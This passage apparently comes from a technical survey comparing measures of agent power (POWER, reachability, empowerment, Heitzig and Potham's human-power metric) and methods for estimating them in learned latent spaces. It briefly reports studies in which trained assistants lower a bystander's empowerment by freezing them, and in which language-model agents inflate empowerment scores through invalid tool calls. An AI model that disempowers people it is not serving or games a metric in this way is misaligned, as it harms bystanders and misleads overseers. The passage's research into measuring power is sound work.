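| D | 0.500 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.0 |

Each of the four hubs comes first on at least one measure.

### Reliable control or more choices

The agent has more reliable control in A but more choices in B. The count doesn't depend on reliability, so B would still score 3 if the agent landed in a random end state whatever it did. A miss lowers POWER only partly, because the agent still collects some reward where it lands. Empowerment falls more steeply, because each miss makes it harder to infer the agent's choice from the end state.

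Which effect is larger depends on B's accuracy, p. If misses are split evenly, B's POWER is 0.375 × (1 + p), which exceeds A's when p is above 78%. B's empowerment exceeds A's 1 bit only when p is above about 90%. Between those two thresholds, B has more POWER than A but less empowerment.

When each action has a certain outcome, empowerment E converts exactly to POWER as 2^E/(2^E + 1). This formula fails for hub B, where it gives 0.61 but POWER is 0.675. Turner conjectures in his thesis that, in deterministic worlds with a state the agent can never leave, POWER is at least some function of empowerment, since the agent can always go to the best state within reach.

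Although hub B has higher POWER, an agent with random rewards would choose hub A over it about 51.3% of the time. A's best reward is usually a little higher than what B offers, but when both of A's rewards are poor, A falls far behind, and those cases lower its average.

The attainable-utility scores favor A only because of which goals the experimenter listed. If the experimenter listed all five end states of A and B, A would average 0.4 and B 0.48.

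### Useless coins and interchangeable rooms

Hub C has the highest tally because coins count even if the agent can do nothing with them. D is harder to judge because it is either the most powerful hub or tied for the least powerful, depending on whether anyone's goals distinguish its end states. If its four end states had independent rewards, its POWER would be 4/5 and it would rank first on POWER too. The count and empowerment would stay at 4 and 2 bits, because neither depends on rewards. The score of 0.5 is probably right if the end states are like four rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, but 0.8 is closer if one room has a telephone and another a workshop.

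Oberman raises a related objection to each measure. We can't tell from a loss in bits of empowerment what someone can still attain. At D, locking three of the four doors lowers empowerment by 2 bits but doesn't reduce reward. A high POWER score can reflect luck rather than control, because a state scores high if it gives high reward whatever the agent does.

The objection about luck does not apply to these four hubs, because a prior that treats all end states alike gives every hub without a meaningful choice a POWER of 0.5. But if C's end state had an average reward of 0.9, C would rank first on POWER. One remedy is to subtract from POWER the average reward the agent would earn from the best plan it could make before learning its goal. This leaves 0.167 for A, 0.175 for B and 0 for C and D, and C stays at 0 however high its average reward. The difference measures the value of being able to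 choose after learning the goal, as the owner of the undeveloped land can.

### How many reward draws it takes to tell A from B

In larger environments, experimenters estimate POWER by sampling reward functions. The difference between A and B is only 0.0083, while the value of the best choice varies a lot from one draw to the next. Its variance is 0.0556 at A and 0.0314 at B. With m independent draws for each hub, the standard error of the estimated difference is

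√( (0.0556 + 0.0314) / m )

With 5,000 draws per hub, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.0042, half the true difference, and the chance of ranking the hubs in the wrong order is about 2%. With 30 draws, the default number of auxiliary rewards in the first AUP gridworlds, that chance is about 44%, hardly better than guessing.

Sampling the same reward functions for both hubs doesn't reduce the number of draws needed here, because A and B lead to different end states, whose rewards are independent. The experimenter can instead assign A's two sampled rewards to two of B's three end states. Each hub's average is still correct, and a high draw now raises both, so about 1,400 draws are enough. The count and empowerment need no reward draws if the experimenter knows the transition probabilities.

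### A measure designed from requirements

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) choose a measure by stating what it should do and proving which formulas qualify. They restate, as axioms, the requirements behind the metric of people's power in their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*.

A goal g is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The person's capability C_g(s) is the discounted reachability of that set, calculated by modeling how the person and everyone else would behave rather than assuming the best policy.

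Heitzig and Potham then ask how to combine capabilities into one number. They start with four requirements:

- The score must not depend on how one labels the goals.
- It must vary continuously and rise whenever any goal becomes easier to attain.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding an unattainable goal must change nothing.

These four imply that the score adds up some function of each capability and then rescales the sum. The fifth requirement is a preference for reliability: moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score. The sixth is that shrinking all capabilities by the same factor, as a delay does, must not change the order of states. Together they make the function a power law with an exponent ζ above 1. Finally, if someone's situation consists of two unrelated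 parts, the scores of the parts must add up, which requires a logarithm. Measured in bits, the result is

power(s) = log2 ( the sum over goals g of C_g(s)^ζ )

A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain scores log2 k bits, the same as their empowerment. With ζ = 2, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, the score is −log2 k if k goals are equally likely whatever the person does, so the scale is symmetric around 0.

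Under the fifth requirement, choosing between two certain outcomes gives more power than choosing between two coin tosses with four different outcomes. With ζ = 2, the sum is 2 for the certain outcomes and 4 × (1/2)² = 1 for the coin tosses. With ζ = 1, both sums are 2. POWER with uniform rewards is also higher for the certain outcomes, at 0.667 against 0.617, although its definition includes no such requirement.

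The hub values below omit the one-step delay, which affects all hubs equally, and assume that the person always makes the best choice. With each end state as a goal, the metric gives A 1 bit for any ζ. It gives B log2(3 × 0.8) = 1.26 bits if ζ = 1, but log2(3 × 0.64) = 0.94 bits if ζ = 2, so the exponent ζ determines whether A or B ranks higher. C gets 0 bits. D gets 2 bits if its end states are four separate goals and 0 if they all belong to one goal, so the choice of goals matters as much here as the reward prior does for POWER.

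The measures differ in how accurate B must be to overtake A:

| Measure | B ranks above A if its accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|
| Reachable-state count | no minimum |
| Heitzig and Potham, ζ = 1 | 67% |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 78% |
| Heitzig and Potham, ζ = 2 | 82% |
| Empowerment | 90% |

### Why Heitzig and Potham reject channel capacity

Their main objection is that channel capacity lacks a clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. However, they prove that if every end state is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational, their metric is never below empowerment in a one-step choice. For example, B scores 1.26 bits on their metric and 0.66 bits on empowerment. The inequality can fail for people who make mistakes, because only their metric takes mistakes into account.

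A system that maximized a person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Under Heitzig and Potham's metric, the best number can be lower because people make mistakes. In a common model of fallible choice, a person facing k options picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The metric then peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, worth 2.4 bits. With 100 options, the metric falls to 1.5 bits, while empowerment rises to 6.64 bits. If the exponent ζ is 1, however, adding options always raises the metric, even for someone who often chooses wrongly.

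Similarly, a system using their metric may ask for confirmation. In one of their examples, the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. By their formula, the system should ask once before obeying, which raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. A system that maximized empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't distinguish intended orders from mistaken ones.

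Another reason the 2025 paper gives is that channel capacity is harder to compute because the optimization problem is non-convex. This seems wrong for a small world with known probabilities. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) restates the standard result that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges to the maximum from any starting point that gives every action some probability. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of iterations.

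Heitzig and Potham also tried the metric in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. They trained a robot to increase the person's power, counting every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The result isn't evidence that their metric works better than empowerment, since opening the door would raise both.

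### Published comparisons

Few researchers have calculated two or more of these measures in the same environment. The main examples are Turner and colleagues' hallway and two buildings, the example from Ji and colleagues that hubs A and B are based on, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments. Others prove relations between measures without comparing scores. For example, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts a theorem that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on average reward when the discount factor is high and the prior randomly divides a fixed total of reward among the states.

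Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, argue that reachability can miss a loss of control that empowerment detects. They trained assistants to help one person, the user, in a five-by-five grid shared with a bystander. They measured the bystander's empowerment by how much the bystander's next three actions affected the future. In one condition, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Compared with assistants that acted at random, those that tried to infer the user's goal lowered the bystander's empowerment in 96 of 100 layouts, and those that maximized the user's empowerment did so in 27.

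Yang and colleagues didn't report reachability scores for these layouts, but an example with two rooms is enough to check their argument. Suppose that without the assistant, the bystander could enter either room and stay there. In one case, the assistant overrides the bystander half the time and sends them to a random room. In another, it carries them back and forth between the rooms on a fixed schedule, whatever they do.

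| Bystander's situation | Count | Average chance of ever reaching each room | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Overridden half the time | 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.583 |
| Carried back and forth | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |

The count misses the loss in both cases. Undiscounted reachability detects the first loss but misses the second, because the bystander still gets to both rooms, though not by their own choice. Yang and colleagues are therefore right about the second kind of case, but POWER detects that loss as well as empowerment does.

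All these comparisons use environments whose rules the researchers knew exactly. No one appears to have published a similar comparison of POWER, reachability and empowerment in a learned world model. As a first test, an experimenter could train a model on the four hubs and compare each estimate with the exact score.

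## How can empowerment be estimated in a learned latent space?

We could calculate the empowerment scores of the four hubs in a few lines of arithmetic because we knew every state, action and probability. An agent that plans in a latent space has only a learned model, and exact calculation fails for several reasons. Calculating empowerment means solving a separate maximization problem for every state. Each problem requires a search over action sequences, and a robot whose motors take continuous commands has infinitely many of them. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm also needs outcome probabilities, which we can't get by counting because a latent vector with hundreds of components almost never occurs twice.

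If a model with continuous latent vectors predicts a single next vector for each action, even slightly different actions can lead to different outcomes. Empowerment is then infinite in every state, as Daubt and Redder (2026) point out in *C-STEP*. A practical estimator therefore has to limit how finely it distinguishes outcomes, usually by adding noise or allowing only a fixed number of skills.

Sometimes an experimenter can avoid the latent space. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, trained some of their agents on images of a gridworld but calculated empowerment from the simulator's states. With a horizon of 32 steps, nearly every cell had the same score, because the agent could get almost anywhere in that time. They therefore added up the scores for many horizons, giving less weight to longer ones. Exact scores like these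 are also the best test of an estimator, when the environment is small enough to compute them.

### Recovering the actions from the outcome

Suppose someone sees only the outcome and tries to work out which actions produced it. The better they can do this, the more information the actions carried into the outcome. One can train a neural network for the task, which we will call an action decoder. It takes the starting state s and the outcome S′ and assigns a probability q to each possible action or action sequence A. If the agent chose its actions with probabilities ω, then

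I(A; S′) ≥ E[ log2( q(A | s, S′) / ω(A | s) ) ]

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the mutual information. The gap between them is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, which is zero when the two match exactly.

The stiff door shows how much a poor decoder can lower the empowerment estimate, even though the agent's control over the door stays the same. The agent pushes with probability 0.4, and a push opens the door half the time. The agent must therefore have pushed if the door is open, and pushed with probability 0.25 if it is closed. A decoder that outputs these probabilities yields 0.322 bits, the true empowerment. A decoder that is correct for the open door but assigns even odds when it is closed yields only 0.171 bits. One that always assigns even odds yields −0.029 bits, although mutual information can never be negative.

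Estimating empowerment also requires finding the best action probabilities, ω. The usual procedure draws action sequences, records their outcomes and trains the decoder to recover the actions from the outcomes. It then changes ω to favor sequences that the decoder recovers easily, and repeats both steps. Another network learns to predict the resulting bound from the state alone, which avoids repeating the search in each new state.

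Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende introduced this approach to empowerment in 2015, for action sequences fixed in advance. In 2017, Maximilian Karl and colleagues published a version for agents that react to what happens. Their version requires differentiable dynamics, which a neural world model usually provides.

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared both methods with a new one, using estimated empowerment as the agent's only reward. In a box with a ball that could move freely, all three methods correctly found the highest empowerment in the middle. For a pendulum, empowerment is highest when it stands upright, because gravity then helps the agent reach other positions. Karl's method produced roughly the right map of the pendulum's empowerment, but only Zhao and colleagues' method consistently trained an agent to balance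 it. The variational methods were probably less reliable because they train the decoder, the action probabilities and the agent's policy at the same time, so an error in one can disrupt the others.

### Linear channels and water-filling

The capacity of a noisy channel is hard to compute in general, but it has a simple solution if the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise. The estimators in this group make the latent dynamics look like such a channel.

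Suppose the agent takes a sequence of small actions u over T steps. Compared with doing nothing, these actions shift the final latent vector by Fu, to a first approximation, where F is a matrix. The singular value decomposition splits F into independent channels. Each channel pairs one pattern of actions with one direction in the latent space, and its singular value σ is the distance that one unit of that pattern moves the latent vector.

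The agent has a limited budget P for the average squared size of its actions. Engineers call this budget signal power, which is unrelated to POWER. If p_i is the share of the budget spent on channel i and n is the variance of the noise, then

Emp = max over p of the sum over i of ½ × log2( 1 + σ_i² × p_i / n ), where the p_i add up to P

The best allocation is p_i = max( μ − n/σ_i², 0 ), with μ chosen so that the p_i add up to the total budget. The method is called water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor under channel i is at height n/σ_i², the water's surface is at μ, and the depth of the water is p_i, the channel's share of the budget.

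Suppose two channels have singular values of 2 and 1, with noise of 1 and a budget of 1. Their floors are at 1/4 and 1, and the water level is 1.125, so the strong channel gets 0.875 of the budget and the weak one gets 0.125. The strong channel carries ½ × log2(4.5) = 1.08 bits and the weak one ½ × log2(1.125) = 0.08 bits, for a total of 1.17 bits. An even split would give only 1.08 bits. With a budget below 0.75, the water level stays below the weak channel's floor, so the best allocation gives the whole budget to the strong channel.

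| Budget | Strong channel's share | Weak channel's share | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.125 | 2.09 |

The score depends on the budget and the noise, which the experimenter chooses, and on the scale of the latent space. If a retrained model represented the same states by vectors twice as long, the second row would rise from 1.17 to 2.39 bits, although the agent would have no more control. Comparing states therefore requires fixing all three.

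### Learning the channel or differentiating the model

Zhao and colleagues' method, Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment (LatentGCE), learns the channel from recorded experience. One network encodes observations as latent vectors, another encodes action sequences, and a third produces the channel's matrix from the current observation's latent vector. The product of the matrix and the encoded actions is trained to match the latent vector of the observation that follows those actions. Decoders must also reconstruct the observations and actions, so that the encoders can't make prediction easy by discarding everything. Water-filling then computes the empowerment score from the matrix.

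Zhao and colleagues applied LatentGCE to images of the pendulum, using two consecutive frames so that the network could infer its speed. The estimates were close to the analytical solution, and an agent rewarded with them learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it. They describe their estimator as unbiased, which is true only if the latent dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise. Otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low, whereas an exactly computed variational bound can only be too low.

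If an experimenter already has a differentiable world model, standard software can compute the matrix F from it, so F doesn't have to be learned separately. Its entries are the derivatives of the final latent state with respect to the actions. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use this approach with known dynamics and add a sensor matrix that selects which parts of the final state count. A suitable sensor matrix could measure an agent's control over a door without including its control over its own arm. The method treats other agents' actions as additional noise, so an agent's score falls when others interfere with what it is trying to control.

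Researchers usually take the derivatives along the path the agent would follow if it did nothing. This can miss a lot. For example, if the agent in the building is ten steps from a key, no small change to doing nothing will get it the key, so the matrix doesn't reflect what the key would allow. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, instead take the derivatives along each action sequence that a planner is considering. This gives a score for a plan as well as a state, which suits an agent that compares many plans before it acts.

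The tests used pendulums that started hanging down, with a task reward only for being upright. With that reward alone, the planner never swung them up and balanced them. With one common planning method, empowerment alone kept a single pendulum upright 59% of the time, and adding the task reward raised this to 100%. For a double pendulum, the figures were 3% and 46%. Two other planning methods using empowerment failed on the double pendulum with or without the task reward. Results were very sensitive to the horizon, and looking further ahead did not always help. These experiments show that estimated empowerment is high in states useful for balancing, but they don't test whether the estimated number of bits is correct.

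Daubt and Redder avoid both the linear approximation and the infinite scores by using the logarithm of the volume the agent can reach. They simulate many random action sequences, discard those that end in a collision and measure the volume covered by the remaining end positions. When they multiplied a drone's navigation reward by this score, its success rate rose from 82% to as much as 99%. The method works well for positions in two or three dimensions. In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, the end positions may lie on a lower-dimensional surface with no volume, so the experimenter would first have to choose a few components to measure.

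### Using skills to probe a state

Action decoders become harder to train as action sequences get longer, and linear channels describe only small departures from a given path. A third approach trains reactive skills and checks how easily they can be told apart by their outcomes. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues describe a set of learned skills as a probe of a state's potential empowerment. If skills that start in a state lead to clearly different futures, the state must offer at least that much control.

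*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method based on this idea, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which trains two policies. The skill policy takes a random code z and behaves differently for different codes. The potential policy takes no code and learns to reach states from which the skill policy has the most control.

Each round of training works like this:

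1. The potential policy acts for a while, typically 100 steps. The state it reaches becomes the starting state s0.
2. The method draws a code z at random, and the skill policy follows that code until the episode ends.
3. A classifier learns to recover z from s0 and a later state s+. The delay between the two states is random, with longer delays less likely.
4. The skill policy learns to reach states from which the classifier can recover its code.
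5. The method averages the expected classifier score over eight random codes. This average is the estimated empowerment of a state, and serves as the potential policy's reward.

The classifier's score depends on a learned latent space. A network φ turns each state into a vector, and the raw score is

f = z · ( φ(s+) − φ(s0) ) / 0.1

The code z is a vector of length 1, so it specifies a direction. A skill scores highly if it moves the latent vector far in the direction of its own code and not in the directions of other codes. The method trains φ with a contrastive loss, which rewards the classifier for picking out the true code from a batch that also contains codes from other episodes.

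### Why the average skill value is a lower bound

Subtracting the logarithm of the average of e^f over all codes turns the raw score f into log( q(z | s0, s+) / p(z) ). Here p(z) is the probability of drawing code z, and q(z | s0, s+) is the probability the classifier assigns to z after seeing the outcome. This is the variational bound again, with a code in place of an action sequence.

The skill policy receives this score at every step, multiplied by 1 − γ. The expected discounted sum of these rewards, which is the skill's value, therefore equals the expected score at a random stopping time. Averaging over codes gives

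average skill value ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment

The first gap comes from errors in the classifier and the second from skills that don't use all the control available.

Suppose the agent stands in a hall with four rooms, can reach any of them and stay there, and has four equally likely codes. If we ignore the time it takes to arrive, potential empowerment is 2 bits. Training has produced skills for only two of the rooms, so two codes lead to each. Seeing the outcome raises the probability of the true code from 1/4 to 1/2, so effective empowerment is 1 bit. If the classifier is underconfident and gives the true code a probability of only 0.4, the average skill value is log2(0.4/0.25), or 0.68 bits. An experimenter who sees only the 0.68 bits can't tell whether the rooms are locked, the skills are poor or the classifier is poor.

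Because a neural network learns to predict the skill values, one can estimate a new state's empowerment after training by querying the network for a few codes, without running any skills. For an agent with a world model, one could presumably train the skills on imagined trajectories and use the model's latent vectors as the states, though Ji and colleagues trained theirs in simulators.

### What the agents learned to do

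The largest test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, where the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and chooses from 17 actions. Without reward from the game, agents trained with SEE unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 in the best result Ji and colleagues found for earlier methods that explore without the game's rewards. The agents gathered wood and saplings, made tools, avoided or killed enemies and, early in training, surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables at night. An agent rewarded only for surviving also learned to survive, but not to craft.

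These results are the best evidence so far that high empowerment goes together with resources and tools in a large environment. However, the classifier saw only 12 numbers describing the agent's inventory, so the score measured only control over the inventory. The potential policy could raise this score directly by gathering materials, which gave it more ways to change the inventory. Placing a table or a plant also changes the inventory, so some of the building may have been a by-product. The behavior doesn't show that agents with other goals would gather resources.

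In two further tests, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When the classifier received all 42 variables, including the robot's joints, the potential policy made the robot walk to the center of the arena and stay there, and the skills sent it in different directions. When the classifier received only the ball's position, the potential policy made the robot walk to the ball, and the skills made it kick the ball in different directions. In BuilderBench, where a robot gripper can push three cubes, the classifier received only information about the cubes. The potential policy moved the gripper behind them, and the skills made it knock them in different directions.

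Ji and colleagues ran LatentGCE and Mohamed and Rezende's variational method on the robot and gripper tasks, and neither did well. With all 42 variables, both left the robot almost stationary. Under LatentGCE, the robot sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where the robot should have little control over it. Under both methods, the gripper disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the researchers had to write much of the code for the older methods themselves and gave them different horizons. But they first checked that, on the pendulum and the ball in a box, both versions behaved as Zhao and colleagues had reported.

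### High scores from trivial movements

Empowerment can be very large even when the agent's choices hardly matter for any goal, as with the thousand points inside a tiny ball. Learned estimators have this problem in practice. For example, a skill policy may learn to signal its code by bending one joint a fraction of a degree. A flexible classifier will learn to detect this, so the score rises even though the robot barely moves.

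As a precaution, Ji and colleagues restricted the variables that the classifier received. In the continuous tasks, they also added noise to the states during the classifier's training, so skills had to produce larger changes to be recognized. They recorded measures that did not depend on the classifier: the robot's distance from the center or the ball, the gripper's distance from the cubes, and the number of achievements in Crafter.

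These checks revealed a problem when the researchers replaced the classifier with a more flexible network that no longer had to use the difference between two latent vectors. With all 42 variables, the new agent was worse even though its estimated empowerment was higher, because the robot ended up farther from the center and its skills covered less ground. In the version with only the ball, the skills barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard method.

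In theory, the classifier should compare skills that begin in the same state. With all 42 variables, this version overfitted to small movements, and the potential policy hardly moved. For these continuous tasks, the researchers therefore trained the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path. In Crafter, that shortcut made the empowerment estimates collapse, although the agent still unlocked many achievements. The researchers returned to the theoretically correct version there by copying the starting state and running several new skills from the copy, which is also easy to do in a world model.

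Letting the potential policy choose where skills began also mattered. When the researchers trained the two policies in separate episodes, always from the original starting state, the potential policy no longer reliably reached the center of the arena or the cubes. Skills practiced only from one starting state give a poor estimate of the control available in states far from it.

### Reading an estimated score

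If the bound is sound and the variables are relevant, an agent that scores 3 bits has at least that much control, but a low score may only reflect poor skills. Comparisons between states have the same problem, because the gap between the bound and the true value can vary between states. If the agent has mostly practiced without the key, its estimated empowerment may fall when it picks up the key, even though its potential empowerment rises. Before concluding that the key is useless, the experimenter should train the skills for longer in states where the agent holds it and check whether the score rises.

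Estimates can also be too high. The bound applies to the true average of the classifier's scores, but the method estimates this average with a value network, which can be wrong in either direction. In the continuous tasks, Ji and colleagues also reused old experience by replacing its code with whichever one fitted it best, which they acknowledge introduces bias. Running the skills from a sample of states and comparing the classifier's actual scores with the predicted values can reveal such errors.

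The score is a lower bound on empowerment only if the skill policy's reward subtracts the average over codes at full weight. Because this term discourages exploration, Ji and colleagues left it out for the first 30% of training and then introduced it gradually, reaching full weight after 80%. Scores from before that point are not lower bounds, and a rising curve may partly reflect the change in the reward. Leaving the term out altogether produced the most capable agents, raising the number of achievements in Crafter to more than 9, but their final scores were not lower bounds.

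The score also can't exceed log2(1,024), or 10 bits, even with a perfect classifier, because the method approximates the average by comparing the true code with 1,023 others. If many states score close to this limit, the estimator can no longer rank them.

Scores from differently trained estimators are not comparable, as Ji and colleagues warn. If one method gives 2 bits and another gives 4, the difference may come from the noise, the number of codes or the form of the classifier. To compare two positions, it is safer to train one estimator on experience from both, freeze it and apply it to each. A comparison of what two agents can do should use separate skills for each agent but the same variables, noise, training time and classifier design.

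### Estimating empowerment from recorded behavior

SEE has to try out its skills in the environment, which is impossible if the experimenter has only recordings of past behavior. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment from such recordings. For each of K skills, the method learns how the agent's discounted time would be distributed across states if it followed the skill. This distribution is a mixture of the present state, with weight 1 − γ, and the same distribution starting from the next state, with weight γ. The method can therefore learn it from single recorded steps, even if nobody ever ran the skill.

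One method represents the future that follows each of K skills as a Gaussian distribution in a latent space. The empowerment estimate is close to log2 K bits if the distributions hardly overlap, and 0 if they coincide. Training adjusts the skills to move the distributions apart, but penalizes actions that differ from the recorded ones, so the estimate may miss abilities that the recorded agent never used.

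When skills are deterministic, paths that never meet get the same empowerment score, however close together they run. Garg and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount of noise to the agent's actions, so that nearby paths overlap and only clearly different futures raise the score.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* introduces a contrastive estimator called EELMA, which converts text observations and actions into vectors. It estimates effective empowerment, defined here as the information that an agent's next action carries about a later observation. In two text games with known rules, its estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. On realistic websites, models with higher estimates tended to earn more reward in three of four domains. The estimator was less reliable when agents did varied but useless things. In a customer-service test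 where all the models nearly always failed, smaller models invented invalid tool calls, and the resulting variety of error messages gave them higher empowerment estimates than a larger model.

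## How can reachability and attainable utility be estimated in a learned latent space?

To count reachable states, we need a rule for deciding when two states are the same. A gridworld has one, but in a latent space of continuous vectors, almost no vector occurs twice, even if the agent returns to the same corner of a room. Suppose an experimenter uses the world model to simulate 1,000 rollouts, each following a random sequence of actions to a final latent vector. There will be close to 1,000 different final vectors whether the agent starts in a closet or an entrance hall, so the count depends only on the number of rollouts.

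Researchers who reward agents for visiting unfamiliar states have long had this problem. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) notes that most high-dimensional states occur only once. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) adds that when agents observe images, visit counts become nearly equal for all states and stop being useful.

Some world models use discrete codes, but there are usually far too many possible codes to enumerate. A common design has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which allows 32^32, or 2^160, codes. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) therefore gives 160 bits as the maximum information such a code can carry.

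### Merging similar states

One remedy is to shorten the codes. Tang and colleagues used SimHash, which multiplies a vector by a random matrix with k rows and keeps only the sign of each entry in the product. Vectors that point in similar directions usually get the same k-bit code. With k = 16, clearly different states shared a code, but with k = 512, almost every state was counted as new.

Another way to estimate reachability is to divide each dimension into bins and count the bins that contain at least one final vector. This works only when the space has few dimensions. *Improving the Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Domains* (2020) aims for five data points per bin, but each dimension needs at least two bins, so a 32-dimensional space has more than four billion bins. Yang and colleagues used 50 bins per dimension for most of their tasks. A task with eight dimensions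 would have required 39 trillion bins, so they measured distances between neighboring points instead.

Distances also give a simple way to count outcomes. We go through the final vectors and keep each one that is at least a distance r from all those already kept. Suppose the latent space has one dimension. From a desk, the agent can put a lamp in eight places, with outcomes at 0, 0.1, 1, 1.1, 5, 5.1, 6 and 6.1 in that space. From a landing, it can go to three floors, with outcomes at 0, 10 and 20.

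| Threshold r | Desk | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 |

The desk has the higher count at small thresholds and the landing has the higher count at larger ones, although the agent's abilities are the same. The count is even more sensitive to the threshold r in more dimensions. Halving r roughly doubles the count along a corridor, quadruples it across a floor, and multiplies it by about 1,000 if the agent can vary ten unrelated details.

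An experimenter with access to the simulator can choose r by comparing encodings of known states. It should be larger than the distance between two encodings of the same simulator state, and smaller than the distance between states the experimenter wants to tell apart. I would still report the count at several values of r, because a ranking that holds at only one of them is weak evidence about power.

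The k-nearest-neighbor entropy estimator needs no threshold. It averages the logarithm of the distance from each final vector to its k-th nearest neighbor, so it rises as the vectors spread out. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version for latent encodings. The estimate still depends on the scale of the latent space, since doubling the length of every vector adds one bit per dimension.

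Counts and entropy estimates both attribute random variation to the agent. If a fan blows papers around the room, the final vectors will differ whatever the agent does. The experimenter can reduce this problem by comparing action sequences using the same random numbers in the model, then averaging over several draws. This can still overestimate the ability of an agent that would have to act without knowing the random outcomes in advance.

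Random rollouts can also miss most of the states a planning agent could reach. After 100 random steps in a long corridor, an agent is typically about ten cells from where it started, though it could have moved 100 cells away.

### Using a network to estimate reachability

A goal-conditioned value function avoids random exploration. It is a network V(z, g) that estimates the discounted reward an agent in latent state z would get for reaching goal g. Yang and colleagues train one with a reward of 1 at the goal, where the episode ends, so its correct value under the best policy is discounted reachability.

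To get a score from the network, the experimenter averages V over a list of goals picked from recorded experience, using the same list for every state being compared. Some places appear in recorded experience far more often than others, so the experimenter can weight each goal by 1 divided by the number of recorded vectors within a distance r of it. The threshold r then affects the weights but no longer determines whether a goal counts as reached.

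Yang and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching a goal within n steps is at least V − γ^(n+1), where V is the correct value and γ is the discount factor. If V = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the agent has at least a 45% chance of reaching the goal within 300 steps.

A learned value may be wrong, and small errors on unreachable goals can dominate the average. Suppose the agent can reach only 100 of the 10,000 goals on the list, and each of those 100 has a value of 0.5. Together they add 0.005 to the average. If the network wrongly gives each of the other 9,900 goals a value of 0.02, those add 0.0198, about four times as much. Yang and colleagues tested their agent in two gridworlds where they knew which goals were reachable. When the agent considered reachability as well as novelty, it chose unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as when it considered novelty alone, but it still chose some.

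### Learned temporal distances

The straight-line distance between latent vectors is not a reliable substitute for this network. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate predictions don't determine those distances. Suppose the agent is at (0, 0) and two goals lie at (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first is closer. Stretching the first axis by a factor of ten moves the first goal to (10, 0), much farther away than the second. If the model's transition rule changes to match, its predictions are exactly as good as before. Straight-line distance is also the same in both directions, whereas an agent may be able to jump off a ledge but not climb back up.

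Temporal distances instead reflect how long it takes to get from one state to another. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define one that also works when outcomes are uncertain:

d(s, g) = min over policies of ln( p(g | g) / p(g | s) )

Here p(g | s) is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in g if it starts in s. Whatever happens after the agent first arrives at g affects both probabilities equally and cancels. What remains is the discount for the journey, so

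R(s; g) = e^(−d(s, g))

where R is the discounted reachability that Krakovna and colleagues used. With γ = 0.9, a journey that is certain to take three steps has a distance of 0.316. If the agent arrives on the next step half the time and otherwise never, the expected number of steps is infinite, but the distance is 0.80 and reachability is 0.45.

This distance is a quasimetric. It can differ by direction, but it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from a to c is never greater than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Wang, Torralba and colleagues build this rule into their networks in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023). If a network has learned that it takes three steps to get from the hall to the stairs and four from the stairs to the roof, its estimate from the hall to the roof cannot exceed seven steps, even if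 no recording contains the whole trip.

Contrastive learning is a common way to learn such distances from recordings. The network is given a state and learns to pick out a later state from the same recording among states from other recordings. On its own, this gives distances for the behavior in the recordings, which may include long detours, while a power score needs the distances for the best policy.

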